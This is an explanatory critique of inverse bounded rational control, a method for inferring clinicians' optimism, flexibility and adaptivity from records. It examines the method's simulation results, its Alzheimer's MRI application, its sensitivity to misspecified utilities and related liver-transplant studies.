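The same thing happens to β at the neutral end, where it is easier to misread. For a neutral agent with a true β of 1,000, the plot of plausible values extends to 200,000. Behavior depends on 1/β, which is close to zero across this range, so all of these values mean that the agent hardly distorts its knowledge. Two large estimates of β can differ by a factor of ten or more without any visible difference in behavior.

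These tests also did not cover the whole model. Jarrett and colleagues show how a pessimistic agent would behave, but their fitting procedure samples the logarithms of α, β and η. It can therefore return a neutral or optimistic β but never a pessimistic one, which would be negative and have no real logarithm. The plotted results show α estimated alone, with β and η fixed, and then β and η estimated together. An investigator with real records would usually have to estimate all three at once, which makes it easier for one parameter to compensate for another.

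### Two doctors who diagnose too early

The main experiment tests whether IBRC can distinguish two kinds of error that produce similar behavior. It simulates two doctors, both with α = 0.5. One is overoptimistic (β = 1.25) but adaptive, and the other is neutral about the test but non-adaptive (η = 75). A neutral and adaptive doctor almost always declares illness after three positive results in a row, while these two do so after only two. The optimist does this because he overrates the evidence, whereas the non-adaptive doctor weighs it correctly but requires less of it.

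Jarrett and colleagues first ran a Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on both sets of records. It estimated the value of an error divided by the value of a correct diagnosis as −2.70 ± 0.31 for the optimist and −2.60 ± 0.29 for the non-adaptive doctor. The true ratio was −3.60 for both. In her slides, van der Schaar reports these results as penalties of 27 and 26 points, each give or take about 3, against a true penalty of 36.

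The IRL analysis therefore suggests that both doctors care too little about mistakes, and to almost the same degree, but both conclusions are wrong. When Jarrett and colleagues used IBRC to estimate β and η from the same behavior, the two doctors' estimates fell in clearly different regions, near their true settings.

If two doctors both always stopped at a lead of two, no method could tell them apart. But with α = 0.5, the simulated doctors sometimes choose the second-best action, and the formula ties how often they do so to the difference in value. After one positive result, for example, a doctor who trusts the test at 80% expects to gain 0.8 points by declaring illness at once, while a doctor who trusts it at 70% expects to lose 3.8. Much of the information that separates the two doctors probably comes from how often they make such uncommon choices.

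This evidence is fragile outside a simulation. Real clinicians also depart from their usual practice because a patient refuses a test, a scanner is out of service or someone enters a result late. There is no reason to expect these departures to follow the exponential formula, and a model with no other way to account for them may fit them as optimism or a dislike of surprise.

The comparison with IRL was also uneven. Jarrett and colleagues gave IBRC the doctors' true utility function and records generated by its own planner. They gave IRL records from doctors who broke its assumption of perfect rationality, and it could fit these records only by adjusting the utilities. They call the outcome "revealing, if not necessarily surprising". The reverse experiment, with a perfectly rational doctor whose own penalty is 26 instead of 36, would be just as easy to run and should favor IRL.

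So the experiment shows that the three numbers have distinct enough effects for an investigator to recover them, at least in part, when the rest of the model is correct. This check is necessary, but a harder one would use records from a doctor built on different principles, such as the misinformed doctor in the Interpole simulation, whose mistake about the test does not depend on what the doctor currently believes or stands to gain.

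## What has it shown about real clinicians, and how has it been used since?

Jarrett and colleagues applied inverse bounded rational control (IBRC) to one real dataset, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study of how memory and the brain change with age and disease. They reported that clinicians seemed less optimistic when diagnosing patients at higher risk. Converting the estimates into their effect on beliefs makes that interpretation hard to support.

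### When to order a scan

The ADNI data cover 1,737 patients at six-month intervals. Jarrett and colleagues removed cases without a cognitive test result and cut each record off at the first skipped visit. This left 1,626 patients with a median of three consecutive visits, so at least half of them contributed three decisions or fewer.

The hidden state is whether the patient has normal function, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. At each visit the clinician decides whether to order an MRI scan. A scan shows whether the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, is small, average or large for the study population. The clinician also sees a cognitive rating at every visit.

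IBRC needs a neutral view of the world to compare with the clinician's. Jarrett and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the records to estimate how patients move between the three conditions and what each test result implies. The candidate models varied around this one, as in the simulations. "Neutral" therefore means agreeing with a model fitted to the study's own data, so a clinician who knew something the model missed could look biased.

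For the utility function, they deducted 1 point for each MRI and awarded 2.5 points once the clinician's belief in any one condition passed 90%. This is an odd ideal because it rewards certainty without penalizing a clinician who is sure of the wrong condition. The simulated diagnosis task, by contrast, awarded points for a correct diagnosis and deducted many more for a wrong one. In the ADNI version, a clinician who overrates the tests reaches 90% and collects the reward sooner, so the standard partly rewards the error that IBRC is supposed to detect.

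The reward also changes what optimism means. An optimistic agent now favors prospects in which certainty comes quickly and cheaply, and being certain that a patient has dementia is worth as much as being certain that the patient is well. The estimates therefore can't show whether clinicians expected their patients to do well or badly.

### What the estimates of optimism amount to

Jarrett and colleagues estimated β, the penalty for departing from neutral knowledge, for all patients together and for three groups. One group carried ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The last two columns below are not in the paper, but were calculated from the formula for the agent's confidence in each model of the world. They show how far the agent's confidence tilts toward the more favorable of two equally plausible models when that model makes the future look one point better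 than the other does.

| Patients | β | Factor by which the odds tilt | Confidence in the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 1.30 | 56.4% |
| ApoE4 carriers | 601.74 | 1.0017 | 50.04% |
| Women | 920.70 | 1.0011 | 50.03% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 1.0004 | 50.01% |

On this scale the three groups are all practically neutral, and the differences between them are negligible. Even if the gap between the two models were ten points, four times the reward for certainty, the odds would shift by less than 2% for ApoE4 carriers. For comparison, the neutral agent in the simulations had a β of 1,000.

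Jarrett and colleagues nevertheless describe clinicians as "significantly less optimistic" about the three groups, "even more so" for patients over 75. The first phrase is right in direction if the figure of 3.86 for all patients is reliable. The ranking of the groups has no practical meaning and may not be stable. After a warm-up, the fitting procedure takes 10,000 random steps in log β, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Where the fit hardly depends on β, its value can drift almost freely, and would typically move from 602 to 2,265 in about 180 steps.

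Van der Schaar went further in her 2021 slides, putting the same figures under a heading about pessimism. Elsewhere she summarized the finding as clinicians being "overly pessimistic" about patients at risk. But pessimism requires a negative β, which the fitting procedure can't return.

The wording matters because it affects the advice. Neutral knowledge is the ideal in this model, so a β of 2,265 for older patients suggests that clinicians were already using the tests about as well as they should. Any correction would be for the other patients, where the estimate hints that clinicians slightly overrate what the tests can settle. If clinicians had instead been too pessimistic about older patients, a guideline might urge them to trust the tests more.

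Even that hint is uncertain, because Jarrett and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for the four estimates, so a reader can't tell whether 3.86 differs reliably from a neutral value. They also compare each group with all patients, including the group itself, and report nothing for men, people without the gene variant or those aged 75 and under. The whole sample looks optimistic while three large, overlapping groups within it look neutral, which is puzzling. The remaining patients might explain this, or the groups might differ in flexibility or adaptivity, but the paper doesn't report those values for ADNI.

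These gaps would be fairly easy to fill, because Hüyük's released code has a separate script for the ADNI estimates of β. A researcher with access to the data could use that script to report the spread of plausible values, preferably for 1/β.

Jarrett and colleagues also used the fitted model to examine individual patients. They drew a triangle with one condition at each corner and plotted how the clinician's apparent belief moved across it from visit to visit. In one case, the clinician acted just as a perfectly rational one would have. In another, the patient could apparently have been diagnosed much earlier if the clinician had followed the rational policy. Such a plot might help an auditor choose which records to reread. It can't establish that anyone made a mistake, since both the belief and the rational policy come from the model. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that any number of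 problems in the diagnostic process could have caused the apparent delay.

### Does the model predict what clinicians did?

Jarrett and colleagues ran the accuracy check they recommend, measuring how well IBRC predicted MRI orders in records not used to fit it. They compared it with five other methods, three of which appear below. The precision-recall score measures how well a model picks out one kind of decision from the rest, and the calibration error measures how far its predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies.

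| Method | Precision-recall (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| Interpole | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | 0.78 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
| IBRC | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.00 |

IBRC has the best calibration and the lowest precision-recall score, though the differences in precision-recall are well within the margins of error. It seems to lose little accuracy by describing clinicians with three numbers instead of thousands of network weights.

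The same table shows that Interpole, Bayesian IRL and IBRC predict the clinicians' decisions about equally well. They describe those clinicians in different ways, so accuracy can't show which description is right.

Two further comparisons would have made the check more informative. One is with a constant guess, which can earn a high precision-recall score if the decision is common enough. Without that baseline, a score of 0.77 is hard to judge. The other is with a version of IBRC that fixes β at a neutral value. If that version predicted just as well, there would be little support for the finding about optimism.

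### When the investigator's utilities are wrong

IBRC treats the utility function as given, so an error in it must distort the other quantities IBRC estimates. The closest theory concerns the opposite mistake. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how wrong a model of behavior can be before IRL infers the wrong utility function.

In their setup, a person with the true utility function R* behaves according to some real process g. The analyst assumes a different process f and looks for a utility function R_H that would explain the behavior:

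f(R_H) = g(R*)

The assumed process is *robust* to the error if every R_H that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R*, for example because the two rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that a model which is reliable when correct tolerates an error if and only if the person behaves as the model would predict for some equivalent utility function. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so collecting more records doesn't fix the problem.

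In their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behavior will be entirely free of such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the result. They cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of behavior led to large errors in the inferred utilities, though more accurate models reduced these errors.

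The same kind of equation applies to IBRC with the roles exchanged, although Skalse and Abate don't treat that case. Write F for the planner, υ₀ for the investigator's utility function, υ* for the clinician's, and θ for the flexibility, optimism and adaptivity parameters. The investigator looks for values θ̂ that satisfy

F(υ₀, θ̂) = F(υ*, θ*)

If υ₀ differs from υ*, the estimate θ̂ will generally differ from the true θ*, and the investigator will report a bias the clinician doesn't have or miss one the clinician does have.

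Even a change of scale alters IBRC's estimates, which grow with the utilities. Skalse and Abate count two utility functions as equivalent if they differ only in scale. If Jarrett and colleagues had deducted 2 points for an MRI and awarded 5 for certainty, they would have estimated β at about 7.7 for all patients from the same records, instead of 3.86, although the clinicians would be no less optimistic.

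Changing the relative size of the utilities causes more serious problems. The ADNI utilities deduct 1 point for an MRI and award 2.5 for passing 90% certainty, so if later visits are ignored, a scan is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing that threshold by more than 40 percentage points. Suppose a clinician values certainty at 5 points and correctly expects a scan to raise the chance by 30 percentage points. The scan is worth 1.5 points to this clinician, who orders it. Under the investigator's utilities it is worth only 0.75, less than the 1-point deduction, so the order looks like a mistake. IBRC could account for it by inferring that the clinician overrates the scan, which would appear as optimism.

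An error in the other direction could produce the result for older patients. Suppose scans are harder on people over 75, and clinicians reasonably set the penalty for a scan at 1.5 points. They would then order one only when it raised the chance of certainty by more than 60 percentage points. An investigator who set the penalty at 1 would think they ordered too few scans, as if they underrated them. Since β cannot be negative, the fit might push it toward the neutral end and use flexibility or adaptivity to account for the remaining difference. The very large β for this group is consistent with that explanation, but also with clinicians being unbiased.

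It is also unclear whether the clinicians had a choice. Skalse and Abate describe work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on investigators who are wrong about the options a person had, an error that can be catastrophic for the inference in some cases. ADNI is a research study whose protocol schedules scans for particular visits, so a record may show no MRI because none was due or because the patient missed the appointment. IBRC treats every such visit as a decision by a clinician weighing information against cost. To the extent that the protocol determined when patients were scanned, the estimates describe the study's schedule rather than clinicians' judgment.

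Jarrett and colleagues warn that an investigator can't choose a utility function arbitrarily, and they offer the accuracy check as the safeguard. But the check can't detect errors that the three parameters absorb, which are the ones that produce a false finding of bias. A better safeguard would be to repeat the analysis over a range of plausible utilities and report only the conclusions that hold across all of them.

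### Following clinicians as they change

IBRC also assumes that a clinician's habits stay the same throughout the records. The van der Schaar lab later developed two methods that drop this assumption and applied both to liver transplants, where practice has changed a great deal.

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, modeled a decision-maker who is still learning what works. A *contextual bandit* is a decision problem in which cases with different features arrive one after another, and the choice in one case doesn't affect which case comes next. In this study, when a liver becomes available, the decision-maker chooses a patient from the waiting list using eight features, such as age and blood-test results. The method assumes that the decision-maker gives each feature a weight, and infers from the choices how those weights changed over time. A more flexible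 version assumes only that the weights change gradually.

Hüyük and colleagues applied this version to US records of patients registered for a liver transplant between 1995 and 2020. In 2000, INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, was the least important of the eight features. It became more important after 2002, when the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score came into use. MELD combines INR with two other blood measures, creatinine and bilirubin, to rate how sick a patient is. The method had no information about the new score, so the timing of its introduction supports the result independently. The ADNI estimates lack such outside support.

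The match isn't perfect, though, because bilirubin is also part of MELD but its importance didn't rise until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest, after seeing the result, that its lower weight in the score may explain the delay. Allocation policy also helps determine who receives a liver, so the changing weights may reflect hospitals following new rules, even if clinicians learned nothing new about which patients benefit.

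Simulations gave a cleaner test because the true weights were known. For a decision-maker who switched abruptly to the correct weights, the flexible version had an average error of 0.150, compared with 0.262 for an IRL method that assumed fixed weights. Splitting the records into five or ten periods and running IRL on each did worse than assuming fixed weights, probably because each period had too little data.

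In *Inverse Online Learning*, Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) studied a different transplant decision: whether a treatment center accepts a liver offered to one of its patients. They assumed that the center accepts when it believes the transplant will help enough, whether or not that belief is right. A neural network models how the belief changes as the center sees what happens to earlier patients, and these changes need not follow Bayes' rule. At any one moment the belief is a weighted sum of the patient's and organ's features, so a reader can still inspect it.

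They found that the MELD score dominated decisions when it first appeared and then lost importance as centers came to rely less on a single number. This doesn't contradict the rise of INR in the earlier study, which examined who received an organ and used the components of MELD instead of the score itself. The method also predicted acceptances slightly better than a deep network trained to copy them, with an area under the curve of 0.824 compared with 0.803 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A rival method that assumed centers knew the true benefit of each transplant scored only 0.553. Chan and colleagues attributed the low score to unrealistic causal assumptions, so it is at most weak evidence that the centers' beliefs were mistaken.

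The connection between these methods and inverse decision modeling (IDM) varies. Hüyük and colleagues cite the IDM paper for the aim of describing behavior interpretably. Van der Schaar's slides list their method as work within the framework, with changing beliefs about utilities as the descriptive parameter. Four of the six methods on that list appeared before the IDM paper, so they were placed in the framework afterward. Chan and colleagues pursue the same aim and cite both Interpole and inverse contextual bandits, but not the IDM paper. Neither transplant study estimates flexibility, optimism or adaptivity, so neither tests the ADNI findings.

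Both studies also come from the group that devised the framework, so they are poor evidence of wider use. Other work addresses related problems under similar names. *IBCB* (2024), for instance, presents an efficient way to learn an expert's evolving behavior from records when the rewards are hidden. An IDM study would also need to set a standard and measure how far the expert falls short of it.
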